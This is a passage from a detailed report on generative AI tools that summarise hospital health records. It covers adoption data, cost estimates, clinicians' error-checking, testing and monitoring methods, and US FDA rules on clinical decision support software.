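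One possible explanation is that clinicians read some summaries without clicking on anything, so the 14.2% undercounts real use. Another is that participants reported less strain because they expected the new tool to help. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* acknowledges that participants could not be blinded, so they knew they had received it. The 1.2 seconds came from the record system, so expectations are less likely to have affected that figure than the survey scores.

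Yesil Science's claim that doctors are rejecting software that helps them goes beyond the data. The tool writes summaries automatically, and a doctor who saw the patient last month may not need one. Still, use halved within three months, so many people probably tried the tool and decided that it wasn't worth their time. More than half of users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, but this figure combines the two complaints, so it doesn't show how many users had found errors.

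One limitation was that the tool could read at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations. The character limit is about 4,000 words, or a fifteenth of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin.

Hartford had a similar experience, according to Lin's (2026) notes from Epic's users' meeting in August, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*. Its outpatient clinicians quickly stopped using the chart summaries. In one case, the tool summarised the record of a patient who was losing weight, but it did not have access to the radiology study that had found a lung mass. The clinician considered the summary misleading. Another patient's summary covered 21 problems and hardly reduced the reading. Hartford shelved the outpatient summaries, but its hospital doctors were delighted with the drafts of the hospital course.

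The difference makes sense because hospital doctors have to write an account of the stay anyway, so a draft saves them work. An outpatient summary is an extra document to read, and it helps the clinician only if it replaces reading the chart. But even drafts of required documents aren't always usable. Shah and colleagues report that in Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the pre-visit histories written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the shift summaries drafted for nurses.

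Clinicians may also be more likely to keep using a tool that answers their own questions. Yuksel found that use of the Brussels assistant held up over five months, though the study had no comparison group and clinicians chose whether to use the assistant.

### What the saved minutes are worth

Savings in minutes often reappear as savings in money. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat window saves Stanford about $2.2 million a year. They assume that about 100 people a day ask three questions each, that every question saves ten minutes of searching, and that an hour of a physician's time costs $120:

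100 × 3 × 10 ÷ 60 × $120 × 365 = $2.19 million

The number of users and questions comes from ChatEHR's logs, but the ten minutes is an assumption. The savings that other studies measured give much lower totals in the same formula:

| Time saved per question | Source of the figure | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Assumption by Shah and colleagues | $2,190,000 |
| 3.64 minutes | Scout trial | $797,000 |
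| 2.9 minutes | Stanford discharge pilot | $635,000 |
| 0.85 minutes | Heart-failure summaries | $186,000 |
| 1.2 seconds | UCLA trial | $4,400 |

At 2.9 minutes, the estimate falls by 71%, to about $640,000. At the UCLA figure, the savings would not cover ChatEHR's language model bill of about $20,000 a year.

None of these studies measured ChatEHR, and asking a chat window a question is a different task from writing a discharge summary. Finding out whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy could take more than ten minutes in a very long chart and seconds in a short one. Ten minutes could therefore be right, but the table shows how much of the $2.2 million depends on that unmeasured figure.

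The formula also leaves out the time users spend checking answers. It uses a physician's median pay for every user, although 391 of the 815 clinicians Shah and colleagues list as users were residents, fellows or advanced practice providers, who usually earn less. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work, so the hospital may see little of this money. Use of ChatEHR has grown since they made the estimate, which would raise the total.

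### The clinician as the safety check

Hospitals and software companies usually respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews the output before acting on it. Stanford's training video for ChatEHR, for example, stresses that users must verify answers before basing decisions on them.

Clinicians are well placed to catch errors in an AI-written draft. They can open the full record, may know things about the patient that nobody wrote down, and are trained to notice a dose or diagnosis that makes no sense. Doctors already read notes by colleagues and trainees this way. If clinicians catch the errors, a draft with a few mistakes can be as safe as a perfect one, and hospitals don't have to wait for a model that makes no mistakes.

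But this works only if the clinician looks at the part that is wrong and recognises the mistake, usually in a few minutes. People often fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shah and colleagues list it among the risks of clinical AI. Becker's Hospital Review quotes William Small, who led the NYU study, as warning that AI can persuade clinicians that its output is correct.

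Small and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether clinicians catch errors. Ten residents reviewed pairs of hospital-course summaries for 100 patients, one by Epic's AI tool and one by the patient's own doctors. For each patient, a resident read the record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which came from the AI. The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the doctors' summaries.

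Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing which was which. They judged that the doctors' version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons (26%), and that the version that began as an AI draft had fewer in 19 (9.5%). They saw no difference in the rest. They also found the AI-drafted versions more complete.

Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better to start with. This is partly convincing, because the AI drafts were more complete even after the residents had edited the doctors' versions. But the residents also left more false statements in the AI drafts, so some of the lighter editing probably reflects errors they missed. The percentages also overstate the difference in effort, because the AI drafts were longer. The number of characters changed, 617 in the AI drafts and 782 in the doctors' versions,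 did not differ significantly.

The study doesn't show what share of the errors the residents caught, because the senior physicians judged only the edited versions. It also can't show that automation bias was the cause. Small and colleagues list it as one possible explanation, along with the model, the prompt and the study's design. Three minutes may have been unrealistically short. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose small context windows forced it to work from summaries of summaries, and this often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround. In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the doctors' version, the reviewers rated it only slightly better.

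In the heart-failure study, physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions, although they could also consult the full record. They did so selectively, using only the summary for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures but for 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Their answers were about as accurate when they used the summary as when they used the record. Physicians who see no harm from skipping the record can get into the habit of not checking it.

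A simple formula shows how much checking it takes to make a summary safe:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share of claims checked × share of errors recognised)

ChatEHR's summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each. If clinicians recognise every error in the claims they check, checking 30% of the claims leaves an average of about 1.6 errors per summary, and getting the average down to 0.5 would mean checking about 79%. These figures also assume that clinicians choose which claims to check at random. They would catch more errors if they concentrated on the claims most likely to be wrong, and fewer if the errors were in the claims that look most plausible.

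Few clinicians have time for that much checking. The five Scout answers that Duke's researchers checked by hand contained 187 claims, or about 37 each. At ten seconds a claim, checking one average answer would take 6.2 minutes, longer than the average case took with Scout. Participants in the trial therefore probably checked only some claims, or checked them very quickly. Their work was still good, and a likely reason is that very few of Scout's claims were wrong.

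Missing facts are harder still to catch. In Stanford's discharge pilot, physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated 88 of the drafts as having no potential for harm. The researchers note that physicians could identify the omissions on review and that none changed immediate treatment decisions. However, the count includes only omissions that physicians noticed, and they may have missed others. The feedback also covers few rejected drafts, because physicians had chosen to use 88 of the 100.

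An earlier test of MedAgentBrief suggests that physicians missed some omissions. In that test, MedAgentBrief ran on GPT-4o and included 65% of the key facts that physicians had selected, three for each patient. If each fact had the same independent chance of being included, about 73% of summaries would lack at least one (1 − 0.65³). The pilot used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even if that model included 85% of the key facts, about 39% of its summaries would lack at least one.

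An omission can change the meaning of a true statement, as in the draft whose risk the physician and the two adjudicators disagreed about. The draft correctly reported that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading the draft would assume that the oral drug continued the treatment, and might stop it too early. A physician who didn't know the patient could easily have missed the omission.

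### Whether citations make checking quick

Developers have mainly responded to the shortage of time by adding citations, so that a clinician can check a claim with a click instead of a search. If each check took three seconds, a clinician could check 37 claims in under two minutes. After the NYU study, Epic and NYU Langone linked the facts in the drafts to the original notes. MedAgentBrief also linked each statement to its source, and physicians in the pilot reported no citation errors.

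The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study said they especially valued the references, which made it easier to resolve conflicts between notes. But the references were at the bottom of the summary, so they had to scroll down and back to check one. They asked for sources that appeared when they moved the cursor over a claim, and some wanted to see who had written the original entry, to help them judge how far to trust it. Scout's evidence cards are closer to this, since they show the relevant lines of the note.

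A citation can also make a false claim look correct. Some of the errors found in Duke's hand check repeated outdated information, so the cited note would match the claim. To catch such an error, a clinician would need to see the later, uncited note. Software could help by showing the newest entry on the same subject beside the cited one.

Links may also make readers less careful, because a claim with a link looks as if someone has already checked it. These studies cannot settle the question because none compared the same summary with and without its citations. Duke compared Scout with the ordinary record, Verma and colleagues compared cited summaries with no summaries, and NYU Langone added its links after the study ended.

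More trials are coming. NYU Langone plans to randomly assign clinicians to have the tool or not, and to measure note quality and time spent on notes. Veeva lists a randomised trial of the chart-review tool Evidently. Syfrah lists another in which about 90 hospital physicians either receive AI drafts of their handover notes or write them as usual. Those who get drafts must review and edit them, and the researchers will measure writing time and exhaustion. To learn whether the review catches errors, they would also have to count the errors in the drafts and in the finished notes.

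## Tests before launch and checks after it

Clinicians miss some of the mistakes in AI summaries, so a hospital needs to know how many mistakes a tool makes, and how serious they are, before anyone relies on it. Researchers generally recommend starting with tests that can't hurt anyone, then introducing the tool into patient care in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, proposes six stages for software that helps choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat: tests on past patients, tests on patients from other places and periods, a run on current patients with the results hidden from clinicians, a small clinical study, a randomised trial, and continued checks after launch.

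A tool that summarises records needs much the same sequence, plus some deliberately hard cases and a comparison between patient groups. For each test, the hospital should decide in advance what to measure, what to compare it with and what result would stop the launch. The table gives examples of such results, but each hospital has to choose its own. A severe error here means a false statement or an omission that could cause a patient lasting harm.

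| Test | Measure | Comparator | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Scores on tasks close to the planned use | Other available models | Clearly worse than a model of similar price |
| The hospital's own records | Severe errors per summary | Summaries by the hospital's clinicians | More severe errors than the clinicians make |
| Stress cases | Share of planted problems handled correctly | The same charts without the problem | A missed allergy, or a stopped drug listed as current |
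| Patient groups | Severe errors in each group | All other patients | A clearly higher rate in any group |
| Silent run | Missing data, failures and severe errors on live charts | Results on the hospital's older charts | Notes missing without warning, or a higher error rate |
| Supervised use | Severe errors left after clinicians have checked the draft | Severe errors in the draft | Clinicians sign off severe errors |
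| Randomised trial | Errors in the finished work, and time taken | Clinicians without the tool | Finished work worse by more than a margin fixed in advance |

### General benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. MedHELM, from Stanford, is one of the broadest in medicine. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 health care tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, and grouped them into 22 subcategories. They then chose or built 37 sets of test questions covering every subcategory. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports average scores for nine models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did best at communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85), and worst at administration (0.53 to 0.63).

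All nine models are now out of date, but the method is still useful for shortlisting models. Stanford used early MedHELM results to help choose models for ChatEHR. A general ranking would have been a poorer guide, since GPT-4o was at the 80th percentile on general benchmarks but the 56th on MedHELM. Testing one model costs $805 to $1,850 in computing, which most hospitals could afford.

A good benchmark score doesn't show that a summary tool is safe. In MedHELM, 15 of the 22 subcategories each depend on a single set of questions, and MedHELM does not systematically check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its grading of free-text answers is also noisy. On a sample of 56 answers, the three language models used as graders agreed only modestly with clinicians (intraclass correlation 0.47), although the clinicians agreed with one another no better (0.43).

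Medical exam questions are an even weaker guide. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that leading models can score about 92 on exams, but the best model scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark Mass General Brigham built from health records and patient visits.

The biggest limitation of benchmarks is that they test a model, while clinicians use a product that also includes a data feed, a search method and date limits. The Brussels assistant left out pathology results because they never reached the model, and a benchmark score could not have predicted that omission.

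### The hospital's own records

The next test therefore uses the finished product on the hospital's own charts. Reviewers take a random sample of recent patients from the wards or clinics that will use the tool, generate a summary for each, and check it against the full record. They should also check clinicians' summaries for the same patients, without knowing whether the AI or a clinician wrote each one. In Groningen, reviewers would have trusted most of the AI's discharge letters, but they would have trusted more of those written by physicians.

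*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful but very small test at a group of five London hospitals. The team used 43 patients' records to develop a prompt for GPT-4 and kept nine others for a final test. Resident physicians were willing to sign eight of the nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes, and rated none as high risk. But the physicians had picked patients they had treated themselves, only one physician reviewed each summary, and the results include no ratings of the original physician-written summaries.

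The development stage shows how a change in the answer options can look like an improvement in the software. After the team revised the prompt and the selection of notes, the share of summaries that physicians refused to sign fell from 47% to 18%. But the team had also added a third answer, "yes, with minor changes", and the share of plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%. To learn whether a new version is better, a hospital has to keep the patients, questions and answer options the same.

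### How many summaries to check

None of the nine London summaries had a high-risk error, but nine is too few to show that such errors are rare. If a share *p* of all summaries contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

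For large samples this is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives the results and the time needed if each review takes ten minutes, as it did in London.

| Summaries checked, with no severe errors found | Highest plausible rate of severe errors | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 1.5 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
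| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

If one summary in ten contained a severe error, a test set of nine would still have a 39% chance of containing none. If a set of 300 contained none, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, but even a 1% rate is not obviously acceptable. Judging by the sample that Shah and colleagues analysed, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in its first 12 weeks of general use. At a rate of 1%, about 70 of them would have contained a severe error.

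If one of the 300 summaries contains a severe error, the highest plausible rate of such errors rises to about 1.6%, and getting it back below 1% would take about 470 summaries in total with no second error. If the hospital changes the system to fix the error, it needs a fresh sample, because the original 300 summaries came from the old version.

These figures assume a random sample and reviewers who notice every severe error. If reviewers notice only half of them, as they may with omissions, finding none in 300 rules out only rates above 2%.

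### Stress cases and patient groups

A random sample contains few of the unusual charts that are most likely to cause errors, so testers need to collect or build them. The simplest method is to take a real chart, plant one problem in it, and compare the summaries with and without the problem. To test conflicting notes, testers could paste an old medication list into a recent note and check whether the summary lists a stopped drug as current. To test missing data, they could remove the only note that explains why a doctor stopped a drug. The system should then report that the reason isn't documented instead of guessing.

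The London study suggests several cases to include in the test set. The model sometimes struggled to produce a single discharge plan when specialties such as kidney medicine and cardiology disagreed. Doctors rarely recorded that they had completed a task, so the model had to guess which tasks were still open. Abbreviations also caused trouble, because "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a measure of blood clotting) or "patient". The test set should also include a chart that describes an assault, because the default safety filter blocked some prompts after classing their language as violent, and the team had to change the settings.

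Very long records need their own test cases, with the important fact in the oldest notes and the total length well above the model's context window. Records with documents in less common languages also need their own cases. Open models did well on Finnish records, but a hospital can't assume they would do as well on a letter in Somali. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented stress tests of this kind before clinicians use a tool. Such tests show whether a particular failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the testers chose hard cases.

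Averages can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Shah and colleagues warn that differences in the data can cause such gaps even when the software doesn't use a patient's sex or ethnicity. For example, people who get care in many places may have more of their history in scanned letters. A hospital should therefore compare error rates by sex, age, ethnicity and preferred language.

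Measuring error rates within patient groups needs a larger sample than the overall test. If a group makes up a tenth of 300 patients, it contributes only 30 summaries, and even if none of them contains a severe error, a true rate as high as 9.5% is still plausible. Testers should include extra patients from small groups and report each group's results separately.

A reader can spot a stigmatising phrase in one summary, but only a comparison across many can show that the tool leaves out women's symptoms more often than men's. In London, physicians judged seven of the nine test summaries free of bias, but such judgments can't rule out this kind of pattern. Testers can also change a detail that should make no medical difference, such as the patient's preferred language, and check whether the substance of the summary changes.

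### A silent run on live data

In a silent run, the software works on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This tests the live connection to the record without affecting anyone's care. *The silent trial* describes an AI model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its score on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live data.

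The researchers could score every prediction of a blocked kidney because doctors eventually learn whether the kidney was blocked. Summaries have no such outcome to check against, so reviewers must still read a sample. Software can check every chart with almost no extra work, measuring how often a data source returns nothing, how long each summary takes, and how many charts are too long for the model. Reviewers can also compare the tool's overnight draft with what had happened by the time the patient went home.

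A chat tool is harder to run silently because nobody is asking it questions. One solution is to collect real questions from a small pilot and have the tool answer them using current charts.

Some hospitals already use silent runs, in which clinicians don't see the AI's output, as part of their safety work. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in which the results of a silent run helped the hospital choose settings for an X-ray tool and prepare its formal safety documents. But there is no agreed way to conduct one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites findings that researchers use different terms for silent runs, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow. A silent run also can't show how clinicians will react to the output.

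### Supervised use and randomised trials

The next step is to let a small number of clinicians use the tool while someone watches closely for errors. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, by Liang, Colston and colleagues, describes a Stanford pilot in which 26 doctors, nurses and case managers generated 783 hospital summaries over two months and commented on 124 of them (16%). A language model split the comments into 331 parts and sorted them by topic, and clinicians refined the categories. Users praised the citations, but their comments showed that the tool was weak at putting events in order. In about 62% of the feedback, users judged a summary helpful and free of errors. Some of the errors they found could have affected care.

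Collecting comments is an easy way to learn what kinds of errors occur, but it can't give an error rate, because 84% of summaries received no comments. A second reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the drafts and of the finished notes to estimate the error rate and how many errors clinicians catch.

Pilots often measure clinicians' satisfaction. AMIA's *Generative AI Enters the Hospital* (2026), a conference programme from the American Medical Informatics Association, includes a study in which 22 clinicians at Inova, a health system in Virginia, tested Epic's inpatient summaries. They reported less mental effort, felt more efficient and were willing to recommend the tool. Those are good reasons to continue, but clinicians could give the same answers about a tool that regularly left out allergies.

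Inova then began expanding the tool to 222 clinicians in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using it on different, randomly chosen dates until everyone has it. Each group provides comparison data before its start date. The design suits a hospital that intends to give everyone the tool anyway, but the results can be hard to interpret if the vendor updates the software during the trial.

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the tool helps clinicians work faster or write better notes, but it is poorly suited to detecting rare errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe errors from 1% to 2% of summaries, a trial would need about 2,300 summaries in each group. Reviewing all 4,600 at ten minutes each would take about 770 hours. A hospital therefore needs the earlier tests and continued checks as well as the trial.

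Researchers have agreed on several checklists for reporting studies of medical AI. DECIDE-AI covers early studies in which clinicians use a tool, SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans and CONSORT-AI covers trial results. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, covers studies of language models in health care. Under SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, researchers should specify which inputs the AI needs, how people work with it, and how the research team handles errors and updates. These details help a hospital judge whether a published result applies to its own version of a product. The checklists don't set a pass mark, so a study can meet every item and still describe an unsafe tool.

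### Why an open chat box can't be fully tested

All these tests work best when the hospital knows what the tool will do. A button that writes a discharge summary has one task, but users can give a chat box any task they think of. Shah and colleagues conclude that no set of benchmarks can anticipate all of these tasks. When they sorted the questions from ChatEHR's first three months, they found 849 different tasks, and only ten of the 20 most common matched a task on MedHELM's list.

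Checking 300 answers for each of 849 tasks, at ten minutes per answer, would take one physician about 20 years of full-time work. Many of the tasks overlap, so a hospital could test fewer. But the estimate leaves out follow-up questions and different date ranges, and users would think of new tasks during the testing. AMIA's programme describes a tool that 73 clinicians in Philadelphia first used mostly for summaries. Once they could write their own prompts, they began using it to draft handovers and extract billing information, so tests of the summaries would no longer have covered much of its use.

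A hospital can launch the system with a few tested tasks, each with its own button and fixed instructions, and add others as it tests them. Shah and colleagues take this approach with fixed tasks, which they call automations. Each automation has a set of reference cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on.

Narrowing the scope rules out some useful questions. The Stanford pathologist who found a patient's earlier diagnosis through ChatEHR had a need that preset buttons probably wouldn't have covered. A reasonable compromise would be to allow open questions that lead to a passage the user can read, and to restrict those whose answers are hard to check, such as dose calculations and statements that something never happened.

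Some tasks, such as putting readings in date order, don't need a model because ordinary software can do them perfectly. Taiwanese hospitals used a model to arrange eight hours of temperatures, pulses and blood pressures this way for nurses' handover notes, and it sometimes invented an average temperature. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the team stopped using the model for this task because a stricter prompt and checks by nurses still left too much risk.

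This is a good example of a stopping point. The team didn't wait for an injury or assume that nurses would catch every invented number. They withdrew only the part that failed, and the rest of the tool still seems to save time.

### Monitoring at Stanford

Testing doesn't cover every use, so hospitals have to keep checking after launch. Stanford's rules for this, which date from 2023, sort each proposed tool by risk. The hospital then carries out a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable models") assessment and, where appropriate, an ethics review that asks the people affected about benefits, burdens and whether to notify patients. ChatEHR's pilot began with 15 testers in January 2025, and hospital executives approved the full launch in August after seeing the results. Shah and colleagues don't report how many unsupported claims per summary would have stopped the launch.

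*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford checks system integrity, performance and impact after launch. System integrity means the software runs without errors and changes elsewhere in the hospital's computers haven't broken it. Performance means its output stays accurate as medical practice and records change. Impact means it still helps patients or clinicians.

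A tool can be accurate and still change little about patients' care. For example, one of ChatEHR's automations looks for patients who might qualify for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred for inpatient hospice care.

Keyes and colleagues also recommend that each monitoring plan state which numbers to watch, when to review them, and who must do what if they change. Monitoring cannot protect patients if no one has the authority to switch the tool off.

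Stanford logs the chat window's response times and failures, the data users select and the questions they ask. Software sorts the questions by task, though clinicians agreed with its labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. An LLM judge checks the summaries in a 10% sample of conversations for unsupported claims. In the first 12 weeks, the sample contained 719 summaries.

A weekly sample of 60 summaries can reveal a large change in the average number of errors, but a rise in severe errors takes longer to detect. If the share of summaries with severe errors rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number in the sample would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital might need a month or more to be confident that the rate had risen. It would also need a separate check for omissions.

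### Feedback from users

User feedback is the easiest way to spot a fault, but few users give it. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated answers, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. Gao and colleagues report that users in Scout's pilot at Duke rated 277 of 6,641 answers (4.2%). Users gave 62.5% of these a 4 or 5 out of 5, but 39 answers got the lowest score. A drop in feedback, like the one at the Brussels hospital after its pilot, isn't evidence that errors have become rarer.

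The ratings are hard to interpret even when users provide them. When Stanford users asked for a summary of a patient's history, they approved 67.3% of answers to requests phrased as commands and 77.3% of answers to requests phrased as questions. Duke's users gave low ratings both to show dissatisfaction and to report faults.

The share of drafts that nurses edit is also easy to misread. In the Taiwanese hospitals, nurses revised between 51% and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, month and shift. On one hospital's night shift, the share fell from 80% in October 2024 to 60% in November. The drafts may have improved, or the nurses may have become less careful. The average time per patient stayed at 1.6 minutes, which is weak evidence that the nurses were still as careful. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because they had not analysed what the nurses changed or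 why.

Shah and colleagues warn that users may check AI text less often as they get used to it, and suggest recording how often users open the source documents. A steady fall in that number would be a reason to act even if the error rate had not changed.

### Retesting after every change

A test result applies only to the version the hospital tested, since even a change to the prompt can greatly alter the error rate. Model makers also update and retire models on their own schedules. Carenzo and colleagues call for version control and auditable records. A hospital that buys a finished product depends on the vendor to announce changes to the prompt or model, so the contract should require notice.

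Stanford and Duke both keep reference cases for checking their systems. For each automation, Stanford stores the patient's identifier, the part of the record used, the prompt and the answer that clinicians agreed on. It runs these cases again whenever a model changes. It also periodically fetches some of the same patients' data again and compares it with the stored copy, which can reveal a broken data feed even when the model has not changed.

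Duke designed its scheme for a tool that accepts any question. Clinical experts check answers for each new use, along with a sample of answers from daily work. Duke adds the checked cases to a reference collection, which it keeps in numbered versions. When Duke changes the prompt, the workflow or the model, an LLM judge compares the new answers with the reference cases and flags any that seem worse. Experts can then review the flagged answers and use them to correct both the tool and the judge. The judge needs this correction because many of its flags have been false alarms.

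Reference cases are good at catching the return of a known fault but less useful for finding new ones, because each case reflects a use that someone has already thought to check. A collection can also become easier to pass over time if developers keep adjusting the prompt until every case passes. A hospital can guard against this by regularly adding recent charts and keeping some cases hidden from the developers.

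### The cost for small hospitals

The main cost of these checks is reviewers' time, not computing. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on each of 600 summaries, 300 written by AI and 300 by the hospital's own clinicians, the review takes 200 hours. That costs $24,000 at the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for physician time. Stanford spends about $20,000 a year on the language model for ChatEHR's chat window, so a single full retest could cost more than a year of running the model. Large hospitals can absorb this more easily. Stanford also had data scientists and engineers in its IT department, and Shah and colleagues credit 110 contributors in addition to the authors.

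The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but that most health systems don't have the staff or money for full monitoring. Many small hospitals have no data scientist. Keyes and colleagues also acknowledge the problem.

AI tools need checks after launch because they can get worse without any visible fault. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes software at the University of Pennsylvania that estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to discuss the patients' wishes with them. A routine technical check revealed that its performance had declined. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found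 that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after launch.

Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for drops in accuracy, designed to need as few expert-graded cases as possible. A small hospital could use a simple version of this idea. At almost no cost, software can detect a sudden rise in the length of charts or in the share with no pathology reports. The hospital could then reserve physician reviews for when one of these measures changes or the vendor changes the model.

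A hospital could buy only fixed summaries at first, share reference cases with similar hospitals and ask the vendor for test results for each version. It would still need to run some tests on its own charts, because other hospitals' results can't reveal a fault in its own data feed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI tools in routine practice, so there is little evidence yet on which of these measures work best.

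## What the law requires before use

In the United States, a company can usually sell software that summarises charts for doctors without showing a regulator that the summaries are accurate. This is because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the same product would probably count as a device, and its maker would have to meet safety requirements before selling it.

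### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions in the Cures Act. Software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all of them:

1. It does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
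2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets those professionals check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A product can qualify even if most clinicians never check its sources, because the test depends on what the maker intends. The evidence suggests that clinicians check only some of the sources. Makers also judge for themselves whether their products meet the conditions, and FDA's guidance on interpreting those conditions is not binding.

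FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. Both are looser than the 2022 guidance, which critics had argued added conditions that the law did not contain and held back useful software, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change is that FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that names a single diagnosis or treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA still considers such software a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

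### Summaries, recommendations and scans

A text summary for clinicians fits the exemption fairly well because FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that support clinicians. But FDA's two examples are much simpler than an AI summary of a whole chart. One recommends assessments to do before a patient goes home, and the other gathers possible care instructions for the discharge papers.

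The hardest condition for an AI summary to meet is that clinicians must be able to check its basis. FDA recommends that the software identify the information it used, describe in plain language how its makers developed and tested it, and point out missing data. Linking each claim to its source would do much to meet this condition, but an answer of "no allergies documented" would fall short if clinicians weren't told that the software had searched only two years of notes.

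In one of FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA considers it a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, how the test cases differed from the training cases, or what most influenced each suggestion. A company that builds on another firm's language model may not know much about the model's training data, although the patient's own notes are arguably the basis that matters for a summary.

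Urgency also matters, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. A summary that is exempt when sold for planned clinic visits could be a device if sold for use in a resuscitation room. The January correction removed some leftover wording about urgency from the condition on recommendations, but Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in FDA's public webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA still considers urgency when judging whether clinicians can check the basis.

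Software that makes recommendations can be exempt from device regulation if it gives the clinician a list of options, ranked or unranked. If several antibiotics would suit a patient and the software names only one, it is a device and the FDA's lenient enforcement policy does not apply. Software that interprets a scan is also a device, but software that summarises the radiologist's written findings can be exempt.

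| Function | No images or signals | Supports a clinician's judgment | Clinician can check the basis | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of notes for a planned visit | Yes | Yes | If it shows sources and gaps | Not a device |
| Ranked list of treatments | Yes | Yes | If it explains the ranking | Not a device |
| One treatment, the only suitable one | Yes | No | If it explains the choice | Device, rules not enforced |
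| Sepsis alert | Yes | No | No, too urgent | Device |
| Finding on an X-ray | No | Depends on the output | Depends on the output | Device |

Laboratory results and vital signs are harder to classify. Under FDA guidance, software that reviews a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests fluids can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of decline is a device, partly because repeated measurements form a "pattern". A clinician could type either request into the same chat box, which the guidance does not discuss, so a vendor that wants its tool to stay exempt has to decide which questions the tool should refuse.

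### Tools for patients

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals, so software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. This is because the law relies on a trained reader, such as a doctor, who can open the chart and judge whether a recommendation makes sense, and a patient usually can't do either.

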